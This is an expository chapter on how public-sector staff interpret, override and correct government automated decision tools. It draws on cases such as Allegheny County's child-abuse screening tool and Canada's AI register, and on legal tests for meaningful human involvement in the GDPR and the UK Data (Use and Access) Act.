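# Human Discretion Behind Government Automated Decision Systems

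## What government staff do around a decision tool

An automated decision system, or "tool", is software that public bodies use to score or sort people or cases, or to make or recommend decisions about them. Tax authorities use these tools to assess returns, benefit agencies to work out payments, prisons to rate the risk of reoffending, and child-protection services to help choose which reports of abuse to investigate. Public employees read the tool's output, reject some of it, correct the input data, teach one another how to use the tool, and take over the cases it cannot handle. This section calls these tasks "staff work". Official descriptions tend to focus on the software instead.

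Legal definitions of automated decision systems differ in how much software they cover. California's definition, in the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must issue a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretionary decisions and materially affects people. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes a broader scope. The directive applies even to purely rule-based software if it contributes at any point to a decision, including one where an officer has the final say. Software that summarises an applicant's file for that officer is covered, but software that rejects everyone under 18 because a regulation plainly requires it is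 not, since it replaces no judgement. Both definitions depend on human judgement, so an agency cannot tell whether it has such a system until it knows what its staff would otherwise have decided.

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between permitted courses of action in a case. An override is an official's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. A score of 14 out of 20 is not a recommendation until somebody attaches a rule to it, and without a recommendation it is hard to say what would count as an override.

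### Tools that decide, recommend, score or sort

Some tools make decisions themselves, while others recommend a decision to staff. At the Dutch Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit, the computer made 77% of decisions in 2014, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a calculation that combines risk scores with ratings of a parolee's housing, employment and other circumstances, and recommends either "Retain on Parole" or "Discharge". Parole agents can depart from the recommendation but must justify doing so in writing.

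A scoring tool produces a number. The California Static Risk Assessment, for example, uses age, gender and criminal history to score people in prison from 1 to 5, predicting whether they will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. A sorting tool puts cases into groups that staff then treat differently. California's unemployment agency has software that ranks claims as high, medium or low fraud risk. *When Is a Decision Automated?*, an article on European law and fundamental rights, describes how the British Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels between 2015 and 2020, taking nationality into account.

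In practice the categories overlap. The California risk assessment produces a score, but a 5 is enough to exclude a prisoner from the state's community reentry programmes and place them under "High Control" supervision on parole. Corrections staff cannot change an automated score, and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. In the same prisons, however, counsellors can adjust the result of COMPAS, a separate assessment of rehabilitative needs, when they think it misrepresents the person. It is more useful to ask what happens at each value of a tool's output, and who can change the output, than what the agency calls the tool.

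### Five kinds of staff work

Interpreting an output means working out what it implies for a particular case. Lecturers at California State University receive an estimate of the likelihood that AI wrote a student's essay, and they must interpret it knowing that outside studies found false positives, especially for non-native writers of English. Overriding an output is more visible. When a parolee breaks a condition, California's software proposes a response level, and an agent who chooses a different level must identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors in the parolee's life. Supervisors and administrators can then make their own overrides.

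Staff correct data before a decision tool runs, and outsiders easily miss this work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the staff who take reports of child neglect check the caller's account of the household against official records, and add relevant people the caller left out, before they run the risk software. Training also affects the inputs. COMPAS depends on a 74-question interview, so California's corrections department trains its interviewers and tests whether different staff members get the same result for the same person. Staff also handle uncertain cases, where the software has no usable answer. A civil servant may decide the case of a Dutch parent whose child was born abroad, because the data are not available digitally or because the law is too complicated or expensive to turn into code.

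Most of these examples come from agencies' own accounts of their procedures. They show that staff have the power or the duty to act, but not that staff do so often or well.

### Where discretion goes

Research on this kind of work predates the software. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in 1980 that police officers, teachers, social workers and others who apply policy to individual cases effectively make it. He called them street-level bureaucrats; "frontline officials" is a plainer term. They never have enough time, so a tax office cannot check every return in full. Their rules also leave room for judgment, so one inspector may revoke a permit over a fire-safety breach that another would let pass. Officials cope by developing routines, and the sum of their choices is the policy citizens experience. These routines are not necessarily good. Zouridis and colleagues recall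 that women students in the Netherlands once received a smaller study grant because officials, following an informal code, assumed they could sew their own clothes.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers had shifted discretion away from street-level officials, who often knew the applicant and decided case by case. In what they called a screen-level bureaucracy, officials type forms into a system and check its decisions, and their remaining discretion is in how they read and enter each form. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software makes the decisions, and discretion belongs to the people who build and refine it, although they never see an individual case. A programmer who turns a vague legal standard into a variable with fixed values decides in advance how the standard will apply to everyone.

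In 2020 the two revisited the argument with Marlies van Eck and kept its core. By then, computers were deciding about 90% of the 11 million Dutch income tax returns submitted each year. The revisions mostly concerned which staff are involved. Small teams of developers now propose continual changes to existing systems, and appear to have more discretion than their predecessors did in 2000. Data analysts have joined them, looking for patterns that identify likely fraud or taxpayers who need a nudge. Frontline officials still handle the hard cases, but the software selects them. The three expect discretion over individual decisions to disappear in the longer run, though not everywhere at the same pace.

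This account covers only large "decision factories" such as tax and benefit agencies, not police, schools, courts or social work. It also includes evidence against a simple transfer of power. Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that operational staff in system-level organisations still had freedom to interpret, and that the technology had concealed their discretion instead of moving it.

*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) offers a reason why some discretion should survive even heavy automation. It draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French industrial monopoly where detailed rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could largely choose how and when to do it, and they gained power out of proportion to their rank. By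 analogy, discretion in an automated agency is concentrated wherever formal rules cannot produce a usable result without human judgement. These situations involve uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. A model may estimate the chance of a familiar outcome, but it cannot reflect on a novel feature of a case.

One of the essay's cases is a Los Angeles system that used a survey to rank homeless people for housing. Its designers meant to take the decision out of human hands. Virginia Eubanks, whose fieldwork the essay relies on, found that agencies recorded the same applicants differently, depending on the applicant's attitude and the data collector's ideas of how the system should work. People whom nobody had thought of as decision makers now had discretion, with no obvious benefit to applicants in this case. The essay uses published cases chosen to illustrate its argument. They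 show that such people can gain discretion, but not how often this happens or how much difference it makes.

The disagreement is partly about whom to count. Zouridis and colleagues look mainly at who decides the application, while Pääkkönen and colleagues include the people who collect data and keep the system running. A Swedish case partly supports both sides. In *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022) studied Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people and the first municipality in Sweden to automate decisions on social assistance, the country's last-resort income support. According to municipal reports, software plays some part in 85% of the digital applications and handles 30% of them entirely. One manager said the municipality had filmed a caseworker and programmed the film into the software, which logs into the case system as a caseworker would.

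However, the same software checks whether the applicant has an activity plan for finding work, which a caseworker draws up with the applicant in a meeting. The word "entirely" therefore leaves out a human judgement on which the automated decision depends. Staff also help people fill in applications, settle complicated refusals and review appeals. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen relied on municipal documents and eleven interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers, but spoke to no applicants. Their study is good evidence of where people remain in the process, but much weaker evidence of whether the decisions are fair.

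All three accounts were developed around software that responds to a case and then stops. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) connect the system-level argument to hand-coded systems, whose rules people write. They treat agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps and act on other systems, as a separate type. These systems may have no single moment of decision when an official can step in, and the paper warns that without live monitoring, officials could gradually lose their discretion altogether. This is still largely a forecast for government, and the paper's example, Estonia's Bürokratt assistant, is at an early stage.

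### The ADMAPS framework

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) proposes a framework meant to show investigators what to look at in a particular office. A theory of where discretion goes does not provide this. The framework, Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector (ADMAPS), covers human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making, each divided into three elements. The researchers applied it at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families. The lead author spent eight months there, observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

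One of the tools there was Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Caseworkers complete it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new placement, and then every six months. It was meant to describe a child's needs and plan services, but the state also used it to set foster parents' pay, with higher rates for greater needs. The examples below all come from this use of CANS to set pay.

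| Part | Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human discretion | Professional expertise | Knowledge from training and practice | Caseworkers know to look for the trauma behind a child's behaviour, but the form records the behaviour of the past 30 days. |
| Human discretion | Value judgements | Weighing interests that conflict | An accurate, lower score cuts the foster parents' pay and may cost the child a stable home. |
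| Human discretion | Heuristic decision-making | Rules of thumb for picking out what matters | A team can see which facts are central to one child's case, but cannot adjust the tool's result to fit them. |
| Bureaucratic processes | Resources and constraints | Money, staff and time | A proper assessment includes teachers; overloaded caseworkers interview only the foster parents. |
| Bureaucratic processes | Administration and training | Procedures and instruction | Caseworkers must pass a certificate in scoring, but learn from colleagues how to manage the conflict over pay. |
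| Bureaucratic processes | Laws and policies | Rules that bind staff and tool alike | The state requires the agency to use CANS. |
| Algorithmic decision-making | Relevant data | What the tool takes in or lacks | The form has no place for a foster parent's empathy. |
| Algorithmic decision-making | Type of decision support | Whether the tool predicts an outcome or advises on what to do | CANS turns the scores into a payment rate, with no room for discussion. |
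| Algorithmic decision-making | Degree of uncertainty | How far the outcome resists prediction | A child who seems settled may relapse years after the original trauma. |

When foster parents objected to the pay rate, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the software produced a better one. They feared that the child would lose a home, and a state rule tied the money to a mental health assessment. The framework makes these reasons visible by keeping the parts together, whereas someone who examined only the algorithm or only the staff would find just bad data or dishonesty. None of this would register as an override, because the caseworkers changed the tool's inputs and then accepted its output.

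The study is limited as evidence because it covers one agency and relies mostly on its employees' perceptions. Saxena and colleagues were also testing their own framework, ADMAPS. The framework works best as a list of things to examine, and it does not measure whether a tool or its users reach good decisions.

### Following too readily, and not readily enough

Staff can make two opposite mistakes when using a decision tool. Automation bias is following the tool's output despite available information that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is disregarding the output even when it is useful, often after seeing the tool err. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) discusses both as background to its study of child-abuse screening in Allegheny County. Counting overrides is not enough to identify either mistake, because an official who accepts every recommendation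 may be deferring blindly or may have an excellent tool. Telling the two apart takes some independent knowledge of which recommendations were wrong.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. The tool is a useful running example because the county has published a lot about it and researchers have studied the county's staff closely. The version used in 2016 and 2017 is the most important here because a software fault in its first year caused staff to see some incorrect scores, which accidentally tested their judgement.

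The tool applies to reports that Pennsylvania law leaves the county free to investigate or dismiss. In the basic procedure, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out in April 2024, a call worker hears an allegation about a child and records who is involved. Staff check those details with the caller and against official data, match the names to the county's data warehouse, and add anyone relevant who is missing. The call worker then generates a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 20, the highest. After considering the score alongside the allegation, the call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which opens an investigation, or to screen it out. Investigators never see the score, so it directly influences only the screening decision.

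To build the first version, developers analysed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 pieces of administrative data available for each. They modelled whether someone would report the child again and whether a court would remove the child from home, which the literature calls placement. Rystrøm and colleagues classify the tool as a logistic regression, a statistical formula whose weights an auditor can inspect. This helps auditors more than call workers, who see a number on a screen and must make a decision.

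For most reports in 2016 and 2017, the score came with no recommendation. The exception was a placement-risk score of 18 or more, which triggered what the county called a mandatory screen-in. "Mandatory" was too strong a word, because the rule only moved discretion from call workers to supervisors, who had to approve any decision not to investigate. "Override" had a definite meaning for these high scores but not for lower ones, since a call worker who dismissed a report with a score of 14 had not departed from any recommendation.

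The county has since changed the model and its display. It dropped the prediction of repeat reports, because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse or neglect, and kept the prediction of removal. By April 2024 the software no longer showed a number in every case. A score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 produced a "high-risk protocol" label and set the decision to screen in by default. A score of 1 to 12, where every child was at least seven, produced a "low-risk protocol" label and a default of screening out. Supervisors can override either default and, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, regularly do. The low-risk default is the larger departure from the original design, because the software now defaults to closing cases for which the first version gave call workers only a number to consider.

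## Checking what the official record says about staff

Many public bodies publish far less about their tools than Allegheny County does. Often the only public description is an entry in an algorithm register, a list in which government bodies describe the algorithmic or AI tools they use. An entry may be only a few sentences long, but it is a sensible place to start because it gives the tool's name and the department responsible, both of which an investigator needs to request anything else.

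### How to read an entry

Register entries mostly describe technology, so a reader who wants to learn about staff needs to have questions ready. The reader can start by asking who uses the output, what they may do with it, what training they get, and what happens to errors and doubtful cases.

Departments usually state who uses a tool, but readers can easily mistake the users for the people it affects. Officers use a border-screening tool, for example, but travellers bear the consequences, so a tool "for employees" can matter a great deal to the public.

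Information about what staff may do with the output is harder to find. A department may write that a tool "supports" its officers without saying whether they can ignore a warning themselves or need a supervisor's permission. A useful entry explains whether staff can depart from the output, who, if anyone, must approve this, and whether they must record a reason. It also explains whether staff learn to recognise the tool's mistakes or only to operate it, and what happens when the tool finds only a weak match or the official has information the tool lacks. Someone should also be responsible for correcting the underlying record, or the same error will return the next time anybody runs the tool.

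A reader cannot answer any of these questions from the name of a technique. HHS's *Fuzzy matching tool*, an entry in the US health department's AI inventory, describes software that helps the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) check whether its scientists' papers have completed a submission process. Canadian border officers use fuzzy matching to identify high-risk travellers. A bad match is a clerical nuisance at the CDC, but it could get an innocent person questioned at the border.

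### Canada's first federal register

The Canadian government released its first register of federal AI systems on 28 November 2025. The government's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as part of the AI strategy for the public service and quotes a minister calling it "an important step in building public trust". According to *Here are the 400+ ways Canada's government is currently using AI*, from the technology news site BetaKit, the government left out uses it considered low-risk, such as spell-check and virtual assistants.

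The government put this rough first version out for public comment until 31 March 2026. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, counts 409 entries with 23 columns, which include English and French versions of the same information. The columns include the system's name, department, primary users, developer, status, capabilities, data sources and expected results, and whether the department notifies users. None of the columns Scassa describes covers staff training, overrides or the handling of errors. She suggests adding whether a human oversees the system, and at what point in the process.

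The Government of Canada had promised more than this in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, including information on quality assurance, accountability measures, and how each AI model was trained. The commitment does not mention training for the people who use the models. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and in June the government reported that its draft was on schedule.

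In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 federal organisations. They used ADMAPS as a guide to what an entry might contain. They first counted the answers in columns with fixed categories, such as status and primary users, and marked blank cells as "Unspecified". Das then coded the written descriptions against the ADMAPS elements, noting what departments emphasised and left out, and the other three researchers discussed and revised the codes.

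They found that departments had designed 86.3% of the systems, or about 353, for government employees, so staff have to do something with the output of most of them. But many of these systems search documents, produce translations or answer employees' questions rather than help decide cases, and an official who rejects a bad translation is not overriding a decision.

The study sorts the systems into four groups (information, prediction, prescription and routine operations) but does not count the systems in each. The examples suggest that staff work can differ greatly between systems. One tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers, and an officer in a hurry might miss whatever it leaves unmarked. Another predicts which Employment Insurance cases would have the same result after a recalculation. A wrong prediction could leave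 a claimant's payment uncorrected, with nobody checking the case again.

In about 100 entries (24.4%), the department did not specify its data practices. Other entries list only "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", Microsoft's file-sharing software. Employees write the case files and inspection reports that many tools depend on, but an auditor who does not know which records a tool uses cannot find out who creates or corrects them.

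Departments rarely described training, even for systems that screen people for security risks or help assess medical cases. They often said a tool would connect to existing databases or ticketing software without explaining who would review the results or pass them on.

Das and colleagues found more variety in how departments wrote about uncertainty. Some acknowledged it by calling a system a "pilot" or reporting that they were still comparing its results with ordinary human work. Others played it down. Electronic SIN Automation, for example, uses computer vision to check identity documents for people who need a Social Insurance Number. Its entry includes the phrase "when certain criteria are met", but the researchers point out that poor images and new kinds of fraud can still cause mistakes. A third group mentioned no risks or limitations, even for tasks such as classification, where some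 error is inevitable.

A brief mention of staff in the register can look like a full account of their role. The table lists some of what Das and colleagues found in the register, alongside the questions a reader would still have to ask.

| What to look for | What the register contains | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the output | Security Screening Automation supports border agency officers. | Which officers see the result, and does it follow the person to other offices? |
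| What they may do with it | The software identifies "pre-determined areas of concern", and humans make the final decision. | Can an officer clear someone alone, and does the officer have to give a reason? |
| What training they get | Departments rarely describe any. | Do officers learn when the tool tends to be wrong? |
| What happens to doubtful cases | Electronic SIN Automation applies "when certain criteria are met". | Who checks the documents that do not meet the criteria, and how? |

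### The border agency's name search

One of the study's examples is Fuzzy Search, also called SSAName3, which the Canada Border Services Agency has used since 1994. It finds names that are similar but not identical, so a search can succeed despite a misspelling or a different transliteration. The register entry describes it as working across "multiple different datasets so they are properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked". Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, and produces ranked matches and security flags.

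An officer who receives a match has to decide whether the traveller is the person in the record, and what to do if so. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers do this. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) does not explain it in its list of large IT projects either. It describes the tool there as "a vital resource" for identifying high-risk travellers and goods, and gives the cost of updating it by March 2028 as $34.7 million.

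Das and colleagues note that a flag might be advice, a mandatory trigger for screening, or an informal cue. If it is advice, the officer who meets the traveller has the discretion, and an auditor should find out how often officers let flagged travellers through. If it is a mandatory trigger, that officer has no choice, and the important decisions belong to whoever set the score that produces a flag and to the officers who carry out the further screening. If it is an informal cue, practice probably differs between officers and crossings, and an auditor would have to watch people work because the written procedures would not show those differences.

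An investigator could ask the agency what score turns a match into a flag, what instructions officers receive, and how many flags turned out to concern the wrong person. The investigator could also ask whether officers can record that they have cleared someone. If they cannot, a traveller whose name produces a false match may have to answer the same questions at every crossing.

The agency does explain its officers' work in other documents. On a web page about a planned system for assessing exports, CBSA states that officers will use export data from the system, other sources such as websites, and their own expertise to decide whether to examine a shipment. CBSA also describes the role of staff in ReportIn, an app that uses facial recognition and location data to verify who and where people are when they report to the agency. In the summary of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024) for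 the app, CBSA promises that "trained staff will review every report made by an individual".

The ReportIn summary is much more informative than the Fuzzy Search entry because it identifies who will act and in which cases. But a "review" could still be anything from a careful check of the person's circumstances to a quick look at two photographs. The sentence also describes what staff will do, so it isn't evidence of what they have done.

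A promise of human review also does not guarantee independent judgement. CP24's *CBSA to expand use of AI screening tool at land borders* (2025) reported on the Traveller Compliance Indicator, a tool that flags higher-risk travellers. Bagheri, a specialist in responsible AI development, told reporters that the CBSA seemed to intend officers to make the final decision about who needs a secondary examination, but was worried about automation bias.

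Outside reviewers with access to an agency can check some of these assurances. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an official watchdog, examined how border staff use airline data to select arriving passengers for closer attention. Its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* found weak record-keeping, and training and procedures that were not detailed enough. The review covered a different system, so it is not evidence that Fuzzy Search has the same problems, but it is a good reason to ask to see the training when an agency refers to "trained staff".

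### Looking for an impact assessment

An impact assessment, like the one for ReportIn, is a questionnaire that a public body completes, usually before deployment, to rate a tool's risks and list safeguards. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to complete one for each system it covers and to publish the results. An investigator who finds a register entry with little detail should therefore look for an assessment. The tool may have a different name in each document; the register lists ReportIn, for example, as the Client Reporting and Engagement System.

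Often a tool has no public assessment. Das and colleagues cite a tracking project at Western University in Ontario, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This does not establish that departments broke the rules for the other 96%. The 303 tools come from the project's own list, not the federal register, and Das and colleagues do not state how many the directive covered. Some assessments might also exist without being public. Scassa recommends that the register link to any published assessment and indicate whether an evaluation has taken place, even when the public cannot read it.

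When there is no document, asking the agency directly sometimes works. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the immigration department used AI to review study permit applications. A spokesperson said that the department's automated systems could not reject an application or recommend rejecting it. This implies that a person makes every refusal, but it does not show how officers treat applications that the software does not approve. An officer might well read the lack of an approval as a warning.

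### How much the Canadian study can show

Das and colleagues studied documents, and they acknowledge that they could not see informal workarounds or frontline officials' daily practice. A department may also train its staff well without mentioning it in them. Some of the study's claims go beyond its evidence. For example, it suggests that tools for summarising and querying documents narrow the range of perspectives in casework. That may be true, but testing it would require observing caseworkers or comparing their decisions with and without the tools.

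The government's register had no column for training or human oversight, so a department that left them out was not avoiding a question. The omissions are therefore weak evidence about any one department, though much better evidence about the form, and it is unfair to read a short entry as proof that an agency is hiding something. This does not undermine the study's main argument, which concerns the register as a whole.

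The coding is harder to assess. Researchers who classify text often have two people code the same material separately, then report how closely they agreed, a measure called intercoder reliability. Das and colleagues did not calculate this. They resolved disagreements through discussion, and justified this by citing guidelines on qualitative research in their field. That defence is reasonable for developing ideas about what departments leave out, but less convincing for claims about how often they do so, since another team might have drawn the line between "acknowledged" and "played down" in a different place.

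The study gives no numbers for its most important claims about staff. It reports percentages for users, data, developers and status, but uses vague terms such as "rarely" for the lack of information about training and "a large subset" for the different treatments of uncertainty. A reader cannot tell whether, for example, 60% or 95% of the entries omit training.

The findings on uncertainty have two further problems. The researchers counted words like "pilot" and "exploring" as acknowledgements of uncertainty, but these words show only that a project is unfinished, and an officer needs to know how often the tool gives a wrong answer. The study also does not separate systems in development (44%) from those in production (39%) when it looks at missing training. A department may understandably not have written training for a tool that nobody uses yet, but the same omission would be much more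 serious for a tool already in operation.

One of the four researchers, Shion Guha, also helped to create ADMAPS, a framework that focuses on human discretion and bureaucratic processes. A study that applies it to a list of software was always likely to find these things missing. The result should not be dismissed, though, because anyone can check parts of it without relying on the researchers' coding. No column covers training, and the Fuzzy Search entry does not explain what officers do with a flag.

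### Counting the omissions

Someone could supply the missing numbers in a few days. The government offers the register as a downloadable dataset in several formats, including CSV, which opens in an ordinary spreadsheet. It would make sense to start with the roughly 160 systems in production and set aside any that don't affect how officials treat a person or a case, which would leave few enough records to read in full.

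Two people should separately read every entry and mark whether the department answers each of the four questions about staff specifically, vaguely or not at all. They need to agree on the rules beforehand, with examples. "Officers make the final decision" might count as vague, while "a supervisor must approve any decision to ignore a flag" would be specific. They should also agree on what they are counting. BetaKit found 75 mentions of Microsoft in the register, while Das and colleagues give 46 for Microsoft as a vendor. Both could be correct, because one entry can mention a company more than once.

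The readers can then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which accounts for agreement by chance. The formula is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the proportion of entries on which they agreed and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose they classify 100 entries by whether they mention training, each reader finds no mention in 80, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is decent agreement but weaker than the 90% figure suggests.

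Checking a random sample would be quicker than reading the whole register. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen entries did not mention training, the share for all 409 would probably be between about 73% and 87%. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than "rarely". The government could also use it as a baseline for comparison with the second version of the register.

### The British records

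The United Kingdom has a more demanding form. The guidance to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) describes the standard, which the government first published in 2021, as a way for public bodies to publish information about tools they use in decisions that affect the public. Its template has fields for human decisions and review, and for the training staff need.

According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for all government departments. It is also mandatory for arm's-length bodies (public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, though some councils and police forces have published records.

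The British record has a field for human review, so readers can see when a department has left the question blank or answered it vaguely. The Canadian register has no such field, and readers cannot tell whether a department that omits human review had no answer or was only filling in the columns provided. But departments write their own records, and the British field does not guarantee a useful answer. A department could write "a caseworker makes the final decision" without disclosing how long caseworkers spend on each case or how often they disagree with the tool.

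The number of records has grown quickly. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on an official blog, reported a total of 59 in May 2025. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*, a blog post from early 2026, reported 125. The highest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies, comes from Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent research project. No body had published more than six records, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which administers benefits for millions of people, was one of the two that had published six.

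It is hard to judge how complete the collection is. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope by March of that year. This leaves out arm's-length bodies and any tool that departments introduced or discovered later, and it depends on how thoroughly each department looked. The standard covers statistical models as well as AI, and departments may not always realise that an old scoring formula qualifies.

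A researcher who wants to know how many departments let staff override a tool would have to open each record and read the relevant fields. *Algorithmic transparency records*, the government's search page, lets users filter by organisation, function, capability, phase and region, but not by the type of human oversight. Tesseract's dataset has the same limitation, since it organises the records by public body, tool, description and date.

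The government has examined whether the records are effective, but has given no results. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it analysed published records to find out how well they increase public understanding and trust. It says the work "provided insights" for future reporting, but does not describe them or say whether it asked members of the public. The OECD post mentions a separate review with international experts, whose recommendations the government was still considering.

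Even a clear result on trust would not show whether the records are accurate. A well-written account of human review could reassure the public while staff approve nearly everything the tool recommends. To check accuracy, evaluators would need to compare the fields on human review and training in a sample of records with what staff actually do.

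## Finding out why the record leaves staff work out

The British form has a field for human review and the Canadian register has none, so the design of the form is one obvious reason why the record leaves out staff work. Another may be that the law depends only on whether a person takes part, not on what that person does. A department may not regard its tool as AI, or may want to keep its methods secret. Sometimes the person writing the entry does not know what caseworkers do. An auditor should try to find out which of these reasons applies, because a new field will not help much if nobody at head office could fill it in.

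### Laws that depend on whether a human takes part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) said this right applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Even then, an organisation may automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

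Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency has a good reason to write that an official makes the decision, since this may take the tool outside the article. It has much less reason to say how long the official spends on each case.

The 2023 case made that description less useful as a defence. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness. It gave a lender negative information about a woman, the lender then refused her a loan, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the individual factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the decisions.

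The German court handling her case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not have the information to explain it. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. In this case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was low.

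The ruling applies most readily to government where one body calculates a score and another acts on it. It sets no percentage threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, so an agency whose officials depart from the score in 10% of cases cannot easily tell whether they meet the test. The ruling may also discourage agencies from publishing override rates, because a claimant could use a very low rate to argue that the score was the real decision.

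Article 22 has not changed as of December 2026, but it may. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection and other digital rules. Member states still have to negotiate the final text, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Britain has already replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put Articles 22A to 22D in its place from 5 February 2026, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change does not affect earlier decisions, so an investigator has to check a decision's date before choosing the test. The new articles make wholly automated decisions easier to justify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes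 the move as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

The 2025 Act also defines "solely". For law enforcement bodies, the amended *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of" it. Article 22A sets a parallel test for other organisations. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal guide for employers, the involvement must be active and genuine. Someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An agency can prove authority with a job description, but it needs evidence from actual cases to prove that the involvement is genuine.

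Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers tools that only contribute to a decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding an officer. The impact assessment gives each tool a level from I to IV, and higher levels bring more duties. When the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced the directive in 2019, the rules let software decide alone at Levels I and II but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's visa system, lists the duties at Level II, which include human override, recourse for the people affected, peer review and basic bias testing.

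The EU's AI Act is more specific about what people do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias. The duty will cover many tools that assess benefit claims and visa applications, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools intended for public authorities that are already in service by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) links the delay partly to technical standards, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

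An investigator would need the agency's legal advice or data protection assessment to show that a legal threshold shaped a particular record. The strongest evidence would be a conclusion in either document that Article 22 does not apply because an official makes the decision, especially if the public entry only repeats that wording. It would also help to know whether the agency gave officials more time for the task or only described the task differently.

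Without such documents, the evidence is mostly about incentives. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests that some descriptions overstate how much people are involved. The assessment does not show that the law caused this. The Canadian register is evidence against legal thresholds as a general explanation, because departments there gain little from stressing human involvement and still wrote very little about staff.

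### The "humanwashing" argument

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view of phrases such as "human in the loop". It compares them to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Humanwashing means mentioning a person to make a system look as good as possible while leaving out what that person can or does achieve. The paper argues that the law encourages this, since GDPR protections apply only to solely automated decisions. It also cites a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

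Part of their argument concerns the word "loop". In early research on remotely controlled machines, a loop was a circuit in which sensors sent information to an operator, whose instructions went back to the machine and changed what it did next. In offices, keeping a colleague "in the loop" usually means copying them into an email without expecting them to act. A benefits decision goes out to the claimant and does not normally return to the software, so the first meaning doesn't fit. The word may lead readers to imagine an operator controlling the machine, but the official's role is closer to that of the colleague copied into the email.

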